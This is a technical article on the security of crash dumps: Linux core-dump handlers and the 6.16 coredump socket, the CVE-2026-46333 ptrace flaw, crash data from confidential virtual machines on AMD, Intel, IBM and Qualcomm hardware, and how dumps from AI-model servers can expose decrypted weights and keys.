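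A crash handler can use a pidfd only if both it and the kernel are new enough. Since version 258, systemd has logged the value of the dumpable flag for each crash and included the field `COREDUMP_BY_PIDFD` if it used a pidfd. An administrator can check by crashing a harmless test program and looking for that field in the log entry. If it is missing, the handler used the process number, which systemd's documentation describes as "known to be subject to race conditions".

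Another solution would be never to reuse a process number, as a reader suggested in a discussion of the June 2025 article *Slowing the flow of core-dump-related CVEs* on LWN, a news site about Linux development. The systemd developer Luca Boccassi, posting as bluca (2025) in *Process ids again*, replied that this would probably "break everything left and right" and that pidfds already offered something close enough.

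### The coredump socket

Brauner also wanted to replace the privileged handler altogether. When someone asked in a post why this work had started so suddenly, Brauner answered, "I had it with all the CVEs", and blamed the interface the kernel gave handlers. In a later reply, Brauner said more mildly that the old interface had run its course.

The new design uses a socket, a connection point through which programs on the same machine can exchange data.

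1. The administrator sets `core_pattern` to `@` followed by the path of the socket, for example `@/path/to/coredump.socket`.

2. A server program listens at the socket. It is an ordinary service, so the administrator can give it only the rights it needs.

3. When a process crashes, the kernel connects that process to the socket. The server can get a pidfd for the process from the connection, and the pidfd remains reliable even if someone kills the process during the dump.

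4. The server uses the pidfd to ask the kernel about the dump. The kernel's answer shows whether the dump is an ordinary one or a sensitive one that only privileged users should read.

5. The kernel sends the memory through the connection. If `core_pipe_limit` is above 0, the kernel also keeps the crashed process's directory in `/proc` until the server has finished with it.

The server still has to act on the kernel's answer in step 4, because ignoring the mark on a sensitive dump would repeat the mistake in systemd-coredump. But the kernel now supplies that answer together with a reliable handle on the process, so the server doesn't have to infer it from a directory that may belong to another process.

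Brauner recommends that the server mark itself as non-dumpable, which is sensible because a dump of the server could contain parts of other programs' memory. Brauner also suggests that the server could pass each connection to a second handler that has only the rights of the user whose program crashed. A mistake in that handler would expose only what the user could already read, as long as the server never passed it a dump from a set-user-ID program.

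### Objections to the socket

Brauner posted eight versions of the patches between April 30 and May 16, 2025. Much of the discussion was about how to stop another program from taking the server's place. If the server crashed and an attacker's program claimed its address, the kernel would send that program every dump, including those from privileged programs.

The first version of Brauner's *coredump* (2025) used a socket path in the file system. By the fourth version, Brauner had switched to a reserved address outside the file system, which only a privileged program could claim. The sixth version added a cookie, a number identifying the socket. If the server restarted, the number changed and the kernel refused to connect until someone updated `core_pattern`.

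A reviewer of *[PATCH v6 4/9] coredump* objected that systemd starts a new copy of its service for each connection, which would no longer work with a changing cookie. A server would then have to run permanently. With a fixed path, systemd could use the socket with very few changes.

The seventh version went back to a path, and ordinary file permissions now stop other users from taking it over. The kernel always looks up this path from the host's view of the file system, even if the crashed process was in a container. This is also simpler to administer, because the setting doesn't need to change when the server starts or restarts.

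Stephen Hemminger then pointed out that some network tools already use `@` for addresses outside the file system, which the coredump socket does not support. Kuniyuki Iwashima thought the kernel could do without a special character and check whether the path led to a socket. Jann Horn disagreed because the kernel uses different privileges to look up file paths and socket paths. Horn said administrators should state what they want rather than leave the kernel to infer it, and the `@` stayed.

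Brauner expected the socket to be much lighter because the kernel no longer has to start a program for every crash, a view repeated in the LWN article. Nahor (2025), in *More efficient?*, a comment on the article, doubted that keeping a server in memory for a rare crash was more efficient. In a reply to bluca, Nahor added that systemd is already running but would still have to start a new process to handle a crash, as the old method did. Nahor's objection is reasonable for machines that seldom crash, since starting one program takes little time compared with saving a large dump, and security is a much better reason for the change than efficiency.

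### Linux 6.16 and after

Torvalds added the socket to Linux 6.16 in *Merge tag 'vfs-6.16-rc1.coredump'*. For the next version, Brauner (2025), in *[GIT PULL 02/14 for v6.17] vfs coredump*, extended it so that the server can choose, for each dump, whether to have the kernel send the memory as usual, produce the dump itself, or reject it.

Rejection could be useful for a service that holds valuable keys. The new option lets the server check which program crashed and refuse the dump before the kernel sends any of it, whereas a handler using the older pipe may already have received some of the memory by the time it discards a dump. The programmer should still turn off the dumpable flag in such a service, in case the administrator later changes the handler.

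The redesign has also had bugs. *Commit Graph* includes Brauner's fix to the code that checks new `core_pattern` settings. An earlier change had accidentally reversed a condition, so the kernel checked the setting when someone read it instead of when someone changed it.

There is little sign that distributions use the socket yet. The manual for systemd 261.1, from mid-2026, still describes the old arrangement, in which the kernel starts systemd-coredump "in privileged mode" and that process passes the dump to the service with fewer rights. Systemd supplies the `core_pattern` setting with its handler, so most distributions that use the handler probably default to this arrangement too. Debian now packages a later version, 262.2, which could differ.

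Older kernels are probably one reason for the delay. Ubuntu 24.04's standard kernel is version 6.8, which lacks the socket, while Ubuntu 26.04 uses 7.0. A handler that supports both must keep the old method. Switching is also less urgent now that handlers can use `%d` and `%F`, which fix the 2025 flaws without a new server. But a handler that uses them still starts with full privileges, so a bug in its first few steps could be more serious than the same bug in a socket server.

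### CVE-2026-46333 and files left open

The dumpable flag also controls whether one process may inspect another. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) describes a flaw in how the kernel enforces this, dating from November 2016. Before an ordinary user can inspect a process, the kernel is supposed to check that the process runs under that user's identity and that its dumpable flag is 1. The second check matters for programs that started with more rights and later gave them up.

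The kernel stores the flag in its record of the process's memory. When a process exits, the kernel detaches that record shortly before it closes the process's files. In between, the kernel found no record, skipped the flag check, and allowed access. The flaw did not expose the process's memory or any dumps, but it let the user access files that the program had opened with its earlier rights.

Qualys used the flaw to read the shadow file on default installations of Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, and Fedora 43 and 44. On the Debian and Ubuntu systems, it also obtained the SSH server's private host keys, this time in full. Qualys could run commands as root on all three distributions through programs with an open connection to a system service, though on Ubuntu only while the user was sitting at the computer.

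Linus Torvalds committed a fix on May 14, 2026, three days after Qualys reported the flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (2026) gives it a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10. That score is reasonable for a file leak but seems low for a flaw that can also give an attacker root access. Ubuntu still gave the fix high priority.

Ubuntu advised administrators who could not update immediately to stop ordinary users from attaching debuggers, which also prevented those users from using `gcore`. The previous year's stopgap, setting `suid_dumpable` to 0, would not have helped because the kernel skipped the check regardless of the flag's value.

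The programs could have limited the damage too. The host keys leaked through `ssh-keysign`, a privileged OpenSSH program whose function is off by default. It opened the private key files before checking whether the administrator had turned the function on. If it had checked first, it would have had no keys open on most machines.

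## Crash data from confidential virtual machines (2016 to 2026)

The operator of an ordinary virtual machine can dump its memory from outside, even if the guest's kernel is too damaged to write a dump file. Confidential virtual machines prevent this. AMD introduced its technology for them, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016, and Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMD strengthened SEV. The first version encrypted only memory, so the host could read the guest's registers, including any key in them, when the guest paused. AMD then encrypted the registers too. The current version, SEV-SNP, also protects memory against tampering by the host.

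A host that dumps an SEV-SNP guest's memory gets only ciphertext. Ciphertext hiding, a feature added to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) in September 2023, can also keep the host from reading the ciphertext. On Intel machines, only the guest and the TDX module, the trusted software that manages such guests, can read private memory, as Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). These protections break existing debugging tools. Oracle's *Virtual machine UEFI firmware debug made easy* describes one that lets the host extract startup messages from a guest's memory, but it does not work on confidential guests.

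The host can still read any memory the guest shares with it, mostly network and disk buffers, so the guest has to encrypt secrets before putting them there.

Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. If a guest's kernel crashes, Kata can save the guest's memory and the hypervisor's configuration to a folder on the host. It already did this with the QEMU hypervisor, and a 2026 code change adds support for Cloud Hypervisor. Anyone who can read the folder has the secrets of an ordinary guest. If the guest were confidential, the same procedure would copy its private memory only as ciphertext, if at all, which would be almost useless to an engineer.

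A host's operator also needs a dump when the host's own kernel crashes. In *Add host kdump support for SNP*, Kalra (2025) explains why kdump failed on AMD machines with SEV-SNP guests running. The firmware rejected attempts to shut SEV-SNP down, which left some hardware settings locked, and kdump's second kernel then crashed as well. Kalra's patches make the second kernel reuse the first one's settings. The resulting dump should contain the guests' private memory only in encrypted form.

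The owner of a confidential guest can get readable crash data by opening the guest to the host in a debug mode, making the dump inside the guest, or having trusted firmware or a trusted hypervisor export an encrypted copy.

### Hardware debug mode

AMD and Intel both let an owner create a guest that the host can read. On AMD machines, the hypervisor gives the firmware an address and a length, and the firmware decrypts that part of the guest's memory. A second command lets the host change the guest's memory. *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that both commands fail if the guest's policy forbids debugging.

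The policy is a set of bits fixed when the guest starts. Setting bit 0 forbids debugging in the original SEV, while setting bit 19 allows it in SEV-SNP, so a rule that checks for debugging on one version will not work on the other. A common SEV-SNP policy value is 0x30000, and allowing debugging changes it to 0xB0000.

Each TDX guest has a 64-bit field of attributes. Linux defines bit 0 as the debug attribute (patch by Shutemov, 2023). Swidowski and colleagues explain that this bit gives the host access to the guest's private memory and the state of its virtual processors. It belongs to a group of bits, any of which marks the guest as untrusted when set. According to Intel, the host has no access in production to CR0, a register that controls basic processor functions, but can read and write it in debug mode.

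Shutemov's patch also shows that debugging can conflict with other protections. Without a particular TDX setting, the host can trigger certain errors inside the guest by taking away its memory, so Linux normally requires the setting. With the setting on, the guest cannot report where such an error happened. Shutemov made Linux accept debug guests without it, so they can print a list of function calls before they stop.

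#### Why a key server has to refuse debug guests

A debug guest can pass most attestation checks because it runs on a genuine processor, the signature on its report is valid, and its software can be identical to the production version. On both SEV-SNP and TDX, the report lists the debug setting in a separate field from the software fingerprint. A key server that checks only the signature and the fingerprint would send the data encryption key to a guest whose memory the host can read.

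The server therefore has to check the report's debug field itself and refuse the guest if debugging is on. Intel includes the debug attribute in TDX reports. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing SEV-SNP reports, covers the policy field so that software can compare it with the expected value.

In the original SEV, the guest's owner supplies the policy, which passes through the hypervisor in plaintext. According to QEMU's guide, *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, the hypervisor can read the policy, but changing any bit of it produces a wrong measurement. The owner can wait for the correct measurement before sending any secrets.

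Debug mode is fixed when a guest is created, so an engineer cannot turn it on after a production guest has crashed. The engineer has to start another copy with debugging on, give it dummy keys and made-up data, and try to reproduce the crash. This may fail if the fault depends on real data or heavy load.

Debugging tools have also taken time to develop. QEMU needs a way to request decrypted memory before it can debug an encrypted guest, and AMD and Intel each posted their own patches for this. In *Debug Support for Confidential VMs*, Kalra (2021) proposed discussing common interfaces that could serve both.

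#### A guest that became debuggable later

An attestation report describes a guest at one moment. In a review for Google, Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in TDX that let a hostile host change a guest's debug setting after the owner had checked it. The flaw, CVE-2025-30513, affected guests whose owners had allowed them to move between machines. While receiving such a guest, the destination host could make it debuggable and read its memory, which by then might hold the owner's keys.

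The flaw has a severity score of 7.9 out of 10. Intel released fixes between September and December 2025, before the disclosure in February 2026. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers. Until the fix is in place everywhere, the review advises customers to check the attestation report and use only guests that cannot migrate. After that, it advises them to require a minimum version of the TDX module and review their migration rules, because a careless rule could let a guest move to a machine with the old version.

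Checking the debug setting alone would not have protected a guest from this flaw, so a key server should check at least the debug setting, the migration setting and the version of the trusted software.

### A dump made inside the guest

A confidential guest can use kdump much as an ordinary machine does. The crashed kernel and the second kernel, which saves the dump, both run inside the protected guest, so the processor keeps their memory encrypted against the host. IBM says kdump is safe on its confidential guests for this reason.

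The owner needs to trust only the hardware, its firmware and the guest's own software, all of which already had access to the secrets. But as Misono and colleagues point out, a confidential virtual machine does not protect data that leaves it, so the guest has to encrypt the dump itself. The second kernel can write the dump to a LUKS disk using Xu's patches, or encrypt the file with a public key before writing it out.

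The host can still prevent the dump because it controls the guest's processor time and virtual disks, and neither AMD nor Intel promises that a guest will keep running. A host that restarts a crashed guest too soon will destroy the memory before the second kernel has saved it.

#### Dumps that never finished

Kdump has been unreliable on SEV-SNP. Red Hat's *[Azure][RHEL-9][CVM][kdump] saving vmcore can't complete* describes a December 2024 test in which a Red Hat tester deliberately crashed an SEV-SNP guest on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The second kernel started and saved the text of the kernel log, but half an hour later it was still saving the memory, which should have taken a few minutes at most. After a forced restart, the tester found only a file called `vmcore-incomplete`.

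This happened every time on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Red Hat's *[Azure][RHEL-10][CVM][kdump] saving vmcore can't complete* reports the same fault in version 10. Both reports were still unresolved in February 2025.

In May 2025, the Linux developers fixed two bugs that caused similar failures. Kalra (2025) describes the first in *x86/sev*. An SEV-SNP guest has a page of memory for the saved state of each virtual processor, and nothing else may access that page while the processor is in use. When makedumpfile copied the guest's memory, it tried to read the page for the processor it was running on. This caused an unrecoverable error, and the guest hung.

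With the fix, the guest asks the hypervisor to shut down the processors that are not making the dump, so their pages become ordinary memory. The remaining processor cannot release its own page, so the kernel marks that page as offline and makedumpfile skips it.

The second bug involved memory that the guest shares with the host. Before making a dump, the guest turns its shared pages back into private ones. Kalra (2025), in *x86/sev*, found that the kernel could skip a page next to the one the guest uses to communicate with the hypervisor. Reading the skipped page during the dump caused an error.

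Ingo Molnar, a senior kernel developer, complained about the quality of the code and said that "kdump never really worked on SEV-SNP I suppose", at least since the previous August. Borislav Petkov, who had accepted the patches, replied that the developers had tested the first patch with everything they had and found no problems.

The first bug would explain Red Hat's unfinished dumps, but the cause on Azure may have been different. Confidential guests there often run on a paravisor, Microsoft software inside the protected boundary that does some of the guest kernel's work. OpenHCL is Microsoft's open-source paravisor. An administrator on Azure should therefore test kdump with a deliberate crash, even on a kernel with both fixes.

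#### What cloud providers offer

As of July 2026, Google Cloud avoids the problem on guests with SEV-SNP or TDX by not supporting kdump. Its *Supported configurations* directs customers to the guest's console logs instead, and lists no kdump restriction for guests with the original SEV. AWS and Azure do not appear to publish similar guidance on crash data from confidential guests.

Console logs are a poor substitute for a dump. They usually show which function failed and some register values, but an engineer cannot use them to follow a pointer or inspect the heap. They can also leak data, because the host normally provides a virtual machine's console, so anything the kernel prints there leaves the protected boundary in plaintext. A log is much smaller than a dump and far less likely to contain a key, but the owner should still check what the kernel and other software print to it.

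### IBM's encrypted dump

IBM mainframes run confidential guests in a mode called Secure Execution, in which trusted firmware, the Ultravisor, protects them from the hypervisor. *Attestation and confidential dump* (Eiden and Hartmayer, 2022), presented at a conference that September, describes a way for the hypervisor to dump such a guest without being able to read the result. The owner has to allow this in advance by setting a flag in the header of the guest's startup image.

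Linux kernel documentation's *s390 (IBM Z) Protected Virtualization dumps* divides the process into three steps.

1. Initiation. The hypervisor asks the Ultravisor to start a dump. The Ultravisor generates random values and prepares the keys that will protect this dump.

2. Gathering. The Ultravisor gives the hypervisor an encrypted copy of each virtual processor's registers. The hypervisor can copy the guest's memory directly, because the Ultravisor encrypts each page before letting the hypervisor read it. For each part of memory, the hypervisor also requests the "tweaks", values that vary the encryption from page to page, and some status flags.

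3. Finalisation. The Ultravisor supplies the information that the owner will need to decrypt the dump, and ends the process. If the host fails before this step, it probably has a large file that nobody can read.

The encryption depends on the Customer Communication Key, which belongs to the guest's owner. The host can store the dump and send it to the owner, but cannot decrypt it.

One part of the dump is not encrypted. If the dump happens while the hypervisor is helping a guest with an instruction, the encrypted registers may be incomplete. The Ultravisor flags this, and the hypervisor adds its own plaintext record of the processor's state. This should not expose anything new, because the hypervisor already had that information.

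An administrator makes the dump with `virsh dump`, the same command as for an ordinary guest. The owner then has to decrypt it with `zgetdump` before compressing, filtering or analysing it, according to IBM's *Using virsh dump to create dumps on KVM hosts*. The host cannot remove unneeded pages from an encrypted file, and encrypted data does not compress, so the dump of a guest with 256 GB of memory will be about 256 GB.

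Unlike kdump, IBM's design works from outside the guest and does not need the guest's kernel to start anything, so it should produce a dump even if the crash has damaged kdump's reserved memory. But the host can also take an encrypted copy at any time, including while the guest is working normally. Anyone who steals the owner's key, even years later, could decrypt every copy the host has kept. An owner can limit the damage by using a different key for each guest.

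AMD's list of SEV-SNP firmware commands includes the debug commands but no comparable dump command for the owner. A customer who runs an AMD guest and does not want to trust the host therefore depends largely on kdump.

### Qualcomm's smaller dump

Qualcomm has designed an encrypted dump for phones and other devices that run Android. A device can run a secure guest next to Android, which acts as the host but cannot read the guest's memory. Zhang's *Ramdump for Trusted VMs* (December 2025) described three difficulties with dumping such a guest: the memory contains sensitive data, full dumps from many devices need too much storage and are hard to upload, and the guest has to restart quickly.

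In Qualcomm's design, the hypervisor encrypts a few selected regions of the guest's memory, and Android collects the encrypted copy. Zhang calls the result a "minidump", although it is unrelated to the Windows format. Zhang compared it with kdump:

| | kdump | Qualcomm's design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the dump | 200 MB | 1.14 MB | About 175 times |
| Memory used | 31 MB | 4 KB | Nearly 8,000 times |
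| Time | 8.5 seconds | 0.27 seconds | About 31 times |

Qualcomm's design probably produces smaller files mostly because it collects less data. It saves only regions that Qualcomm considers critical, so it may miss the evidence for an unexpected kind of fault. It also needs less memory because it does not use a second kernel, which kdump has to reserve space for. For a phone maker that receives crash reports from millions of devices, a 1 MB file that explains most crashes is more useful than a 200 MB file that few users will upload.

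Choosing regions in advance also helps protect secrets, because a region that the hypervisor never copies cannot leak through the dump, even if someone steals the decryption key. Zhang plans to follow meminspect, a proposed Linux system for marking memory worth inspecting, and to support other hypervisors such as pKVM.

Zhang also describes encryption by the hypervisor as "more secure" than kdump, which is true if the kdump file is on an unencrypted disk. But Qualcomm's design requires the owner to trust the hypervisor. That is reasonable on a phone, where the hypervisor protects the guest from Android, but it would not suit a cloud customer, who usually chooses a confidential virtual machine to avoid trusting the hypervisor.

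| Method | Who can read the plaintext | What the host can collect | Whether it needs a working guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | The host and its operator | All memory and registers | No |
| kdump in the guest | The guest's own software and anyone who receives the file unencrypted | Anything the guest writes without encrypting it | Yes, the second kernel has to start |
| IBM Secure Execution | The Ultravisor and the holder of the owner's key | An encrypted copy of the whole guest | No |
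| Qualcomm's design | The hypervisor and the holder of the decryption key | An encrypted copy of selected regions | Probably not |

### Enclaves and the problem of damaged memory

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single process, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Gramine runs ordinary Linux applications inside enclaves. A user running a C++ application in Gramine asked for core dumps, because the user's developers were used to diagnosing production crashes with them. Gramine did not support them. In *Crash dumps and/or stack traces*, Gramine's developers discussed what a secure core dump would mean.

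One idea was to encrypt the dump so that only the enclave's signer, usually the company that built it, could read it. Another developer asked whether the encryption would be simple enough to work after a crash had corrupted the enclave's memory. Protecting the key differently could remove some steps, but the rest would still depend on memory that might be damaged. For example, the enclave might produce a file that nobody could read if the crash had overwritten the public key, or write out plaintext if the encryption routine's data had been damaged in some other way.

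This objection is strong for an enclave, because the failing program has to encrypt its own memory, but weaker for a confidential virtual machine. If one application in the guest crashes, the guest's kernel and a separate crash handler still work and can encrypt the dump. If the kernel crashes, kdump starts a new kernel, and IBM's firmware does not depend on the guest's memory.

Participants also discussed printing a list of function calls to a log, which would reveal less than a dump, but it was unclear whether the available libraries could do this safely in the middle of a crash. One developer recommended reproducing the fault in a test deployment and attaching a debugger there, but admitted that this took much more work than reading a production log. Because a damaged enclave could leak plaintext, using a test deployment seems the better choice unless the fault occurs only in production.

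### Plaintext sent by the guest itself

None of these protections prevents software inside the guest from sending out its memory. Suppose a company runs an application with Crashpad in a confidential guest. The guest passes attestation and receives a data encryption key. When the application crashes, Crashpad reads its memory in plaintext and uploads a minidump to the vendor. The host can observe only an encrypted connection, and the processor's protection works as designed, but the vendor's engineers may now have the key.

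By default, a Linux guest that crashes on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, can send part of its kernel log to the host. This helps the operator of an ordinary guest, but the log may contain sensitive data. A March 2022 change to Linux, *Drivers* (Parri, 2022), turned the feature off by default for "isolated" guests. Linux's Hyper-V code uses that term for confidential guests, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* explains.

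An administrator can turn the feature back on with the setting `hyperv_record_panic_msg`. Even with it off, the code can notify Hyper-V of the crash and send it a few register values. Most of these are addresses, which reveal little, but a general-purpose register could hold eight bytes of a key.

A paravisor runs inside the protected boundary and can read the guest's memory, so a crash dump of the paravisor could contain the guest's secrets. Its supplier has to make sure the paravisor does not send such a dump to the host.

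### Checking dump settings through attestation

Attestation can detect an unsafe dump setting only if changing the setting also changes the attestation report. The report contains a fingerprint of the software and data that the host initially loads into the guest. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that SEV-SNP measures the boot loader and firmware. The boot loader and firmware then load the kernel and the rest of the system, often from a disk that the fingerprint does not cover.

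For example, two guests might start with the same firmware, but one has `core_pattern` set to `|/bin/false`, which discards every dump, while the other sends dumps to a program that uploads them. If the setting is in a file on a writable disk, both guests have the same fingerprint, so the key server gives both the key.

The owner can prevent this by extending the measurement to the settings.

1. The owner builds a system image with the dump settings already in it and makes its file system read-only.

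2. The owner calculates a fingerprint of that file system and puts it on the kernel's command line. The kernel then refuses to read any part of the file system that someone has changed.

3. The owner includes the kernel, its command line and its startup files in the measurement that the processor signs.

4. The key server releases the key only to a guest with the expected measurement and with debugging off.

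Changing `core_pattern` in the image now changes the file system's fingerprint, which changes the command line and therefore the measurement. The second guest in the example would not get the key.

The owner has to decide on more than one setting:

| Setting in the image | Safe choice for a guest with valuable keys | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `core_pattern` | `|/bin/false`, or a handler that encrypts each dump | A process's memory reaching a disk or another company |
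| kdump | Off, or an encrypted destination | The whole guest's memory reaching the host's storage |
| `hyperv_record_panic_msg` | 0 | The kernel log reaching Hyper-V |
| Console output | Only short messages that the owner has reviewed | Secrets in logs that the host can read |
| Crash reporters in applications | Removed, or set to send reports to the owner's server | A vendor receiving process memory |
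| Java heap dumps | Off, with no web address for requesting them | Anyone who can reach the application downloading its objects |

Red Hat's tester used a unified kernel image, which combines the kernel, its command line and its startup files in one file. To reserve memory for kdump, the tester copied a separate settings file into a folder for add-ons. A measurement of the main image alone would not detect that file, so the measurement has to include add-ons too.

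The same principle can expose changes the host makes. For example, Kata's automatic dump for Cloud Hypervisor adds `panic=0` to the kernel's command line so that the guest does not restart before the host has copied its memory. If the measurement covers the command line, a key server that expects a different command line will refuse the guest.

Root can write a new value to `core_pattern` while the guest is running, and the launch measurement stays the same. The owner therefore also has to remove remote logins, configuration tools and anything else that could change the settings after the guest has received its key. This is easiest for a guest that runs one service and has no administrators. It is difficult for a general-purpose server, where Misono and colleagues count millions of lines of code in the software the owner has to trust.

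Fixing the dump settings in the image makes an unexpected crash harder to investigate. To turn dumps on, the owner has to build a new image and the key server's administrator has to approve its measurement, which may take a day or more. But the approval step also prevents an engineer in a hurry from exposing production keys without someone else's agreement.

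## Crash dumps from servers that run AI models (2022 to 2026)

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to remove its safeguards. A developer who runs a model on another company's machines can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a confidential virtual machine. But the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so its crash dumps can contain the key, the weights or both.

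Most of the calculation happens on a GPU, a processor with its own memory that does many multiplications at once. NVIDIA's GPUs can also produce a dump, here called a GPU dump. It follows different rules from an ordinary core dump because the Linux kernel does not write it.

### From the encrypted file to the GPU

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model), each stored in two bytes, for a total of 140 GB. The developer has split the model file into 28 pieces of 5 GB each and encrypted them all with the same AES-256 data encryption key. The server is a confidential guest with one NVIDIA B200, a GPU with about 180 GB of memory.

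1. Attestation. The guest and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the key server checks both. A core dump at this point would contain login tokens and connection keys, but no weights and no data encryption key.

2. Key release. The server receives the wrapped key and unwraps it. A dump would now contain the 32-byte key and probably its key schedule.

3. Decryption. The server decrypts a piece of the file into ordinary memory. A dump would contain the key and at least 5 GB of weights. Some programs might decrypt the whole file before moving on, in which case a dump could contain all 140 GB.

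4. Copying to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so the guest encrypts each piece again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and passes it through a "bounce buffer" that both can reach. A host that dumps this buffer gets only ciphertext.

5. Serving. The weights are in GPU memory, along with working data from current conversations. Main memory holds users' prompts and the model's answers, plus whatever the program has not erased from the earlier steps.

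NVIDIA (2025) acknowledges in its August release notes for confidential computing that someone who controls the host could record the encrypted traffic in step 4. The keys to that traffic are in the guest's memory, and NVIDIA did not yet support replacing them during operation on Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. If the keys stay the same until the guest restarts, a dump taken weeks after the weights were loaded might let whoever controls the host decrypt a recording of the loading.

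### Four dumps of the same server

The contents of a dump depend heavily on when the server crashes and the kind of dump. In this comparison, the program uses 10 GB of main memory apart from the weights, and its 200 threads use 64 KB of stack each. The program maps the encrypted file into memory, so a default core dump omits the ciphertext.

| Dump | Approximate size | Decrypted weights | Data encryption key |
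|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump during loading, one piece at a time | 15 GB | 5 GB, or 3.6% | Yes |
| Core dump during loading, whole file decrypted first | 150 GB | All | Yes |
| Core dump after loading | 10 GB if the program has returned its buffers to the system; up to 150 GB if not | None to all | Only if the program still has a copy |
| Stack-only minidump | 13 MB | Almost none | Possibly |
| GPU dump with default settings | Up to 180 GB | All | No, if decryption happens in main memory |

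The size of a dump is a poor guide to its danger. The 15 GB core dump contains only 3.6% of the weights, which is not a working model, but it also contains the key, which decrypts the remaining 96.4% if the attacker has the encrypted file. The 13 MB minidump could be just as damaging. If keys start at multiples of four bytes, it has about 3.3 million places where a key could start, and a computer testing ten million keys a second would try them all in a third of a second.

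Leaking the 32-byte key can therefore be as bad as leaking the 140 GB file it decrypts. The attacker may well have the encrypted file already, because developers encrypt it so that they can keep it in storage that other people can reach. In a confidential virtual machine, the developer has to assume that the host has a copy. The key is also much easier to take out of a company unnoticed, because it fits in a single network packet. Sending 140 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, and a limit on outgoing traffic could stop it.

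The developer can reduce the damage by encrypting each piece under its own key. The server would request a key, decrypt one piece and erase the key before requesting the next. A crash would then normally expose one key and one piece. This protection fails if all 28 keys arrive encrypted under another key that stays in memory, or if the dump contains a login token that the key server would accept from a different machine.

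### Why encrypted weights end up in core dumps

Encrypting the file changes what Linux puts in a core dump, because the default filter keeps anonymous memory and drops mapped files (Linux man-pages, *core*, 2026).

If the example server maps its weights from an unencrypted file, a default core dump leaves them out and is about 10 GB. If the program decrypts the same weights into ordinary memory, they count as anonymous memory, which default dumps include, and the dump can grow to 150 GB. Using private huge pages makes no difference, because default dumps include those too. Encrypting the file is still useful, because otherwise anyone who could read the disk could copy the weights without waiting for a crash. But testing core dumps with an unencrypted model would make a server that decrypts its weights look safer than it is.

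The rule for mapped files has an exception for pages that a program maps privately and then changes in memory. Linux copies those pages and treats the copies as anonymous, so a program that adjusts its weights after mapping them this way could put them in the dump.

An ordinary core dump does not include the weights in GPU memory. Linux never dumps device memory, whatever the filter setting, so a crash after the weights have loaded is less dangerous if the program has released its buffers in main memory.

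Weights are easier to exclude from a dump with `MADV_DONTDUMP` than most secrets, because they are in large buffers and the programmer knows where those buffers are. Excluding the remaining buffers would cut the 150 GB dump to about 10 GB without removing anything an engineer is likely to need. The key and its schedule need separate protection.

### How a GPU dump works

A program on the main processor starts a function on the GPU and usually carries on without waiting for it. If the function reads an invalid address, the error may not appear until the program makes a later, unrelated request. Kaichao You (2025), in *CUDA Core Dump*, describes this problem in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The error messages warn that the list of function calls might be wrong, and the vLLM developers found that the lists were "basically always incorrect".

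A GPU dump records the state of the GPU when a fault happens. NVIDIA's GPU debugger manual, *CUDA-GDB*, describes how this works in CUDA, the company's system for running general programs on GPUs.

1. Someone turns the feature on, usually by setting the environment variable `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 1 before the program starts. It is off by default.

2. A GPU function fails, and the hardware reports the fault to NVIDIA's driver.

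3. CUDA collects the GPU's registers and memory.

4. CUDA writes a file to the program's working directory, unless `CUDA_COREDUMP_FILE` gives another location.

5. CUDA aborts the program on the main processor, which by default leads to an ordinary core dump as well.

By default, CUDA tries to save "all memory regions that it is able to access" in step 3, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for programs that control these dumps from within. This includes global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights. You describes a full dump of a large model as impractical because it can take hundreds of gigabytes.

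An engineer or a thief can open the file in NVIDIA's debugger on another computer, even one without a GPU. Because many jobs run in containers whose files disappear after a failure, You recommends saving the file to a persistent folder. That is sensible for debugging, but a full dump would then outlast the server it came from.

#### Leaving the weights out

An operator can list what to exclude in the variable `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS`.

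| Flag | What it does | Effect on secrets |
|---|---|---|
| `skip_global_memory` | Leaves out the GPU's main memory | Removes the weights and the data from conversations |
| `skip_shared_memory` | Leaves out fast memory that groups of threads share | Removes fragments of weights in use at the time |
| `skip_local_memory` | Leaves out each thread's own memory | Removes other temporary values |
| `skip_constbank_memory` | Leaves out constant memory, which can hold the inputs to a function | Removes settings and addresses, and rarely any weights |
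| `log_only` | Writes no dump and logs the type of fault, its location and the function calls | Removes all memory contents |

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about `skip_global_memory`. The debugger manual describes it as leaving out both global and constant memory. The programming reference describes it as removing only global data "that does not belong to any context", a context being a program's own working space on the GPU. Taken literally, the second description could mean that the weights stay in the dump. You uses the flag specifically to avoid dumping a model that fills the GPU, so the manual is probably right about global memory. An operator can confirm this with a test dump, since 140 GB of weights would be obvious from the file's size.

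The manual seems to be out of date about constant memory. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, constant memory has had its own flag since CUDA 12.6, so an operator who wants to exclude both kinds of memory has to set both flags.

No flag removes the registers from the dump. They can contain weights that the GPU was multiplying when it failed, but a large GPU has only tens of megabytes of registers, less than a thousandth of the example model's size.

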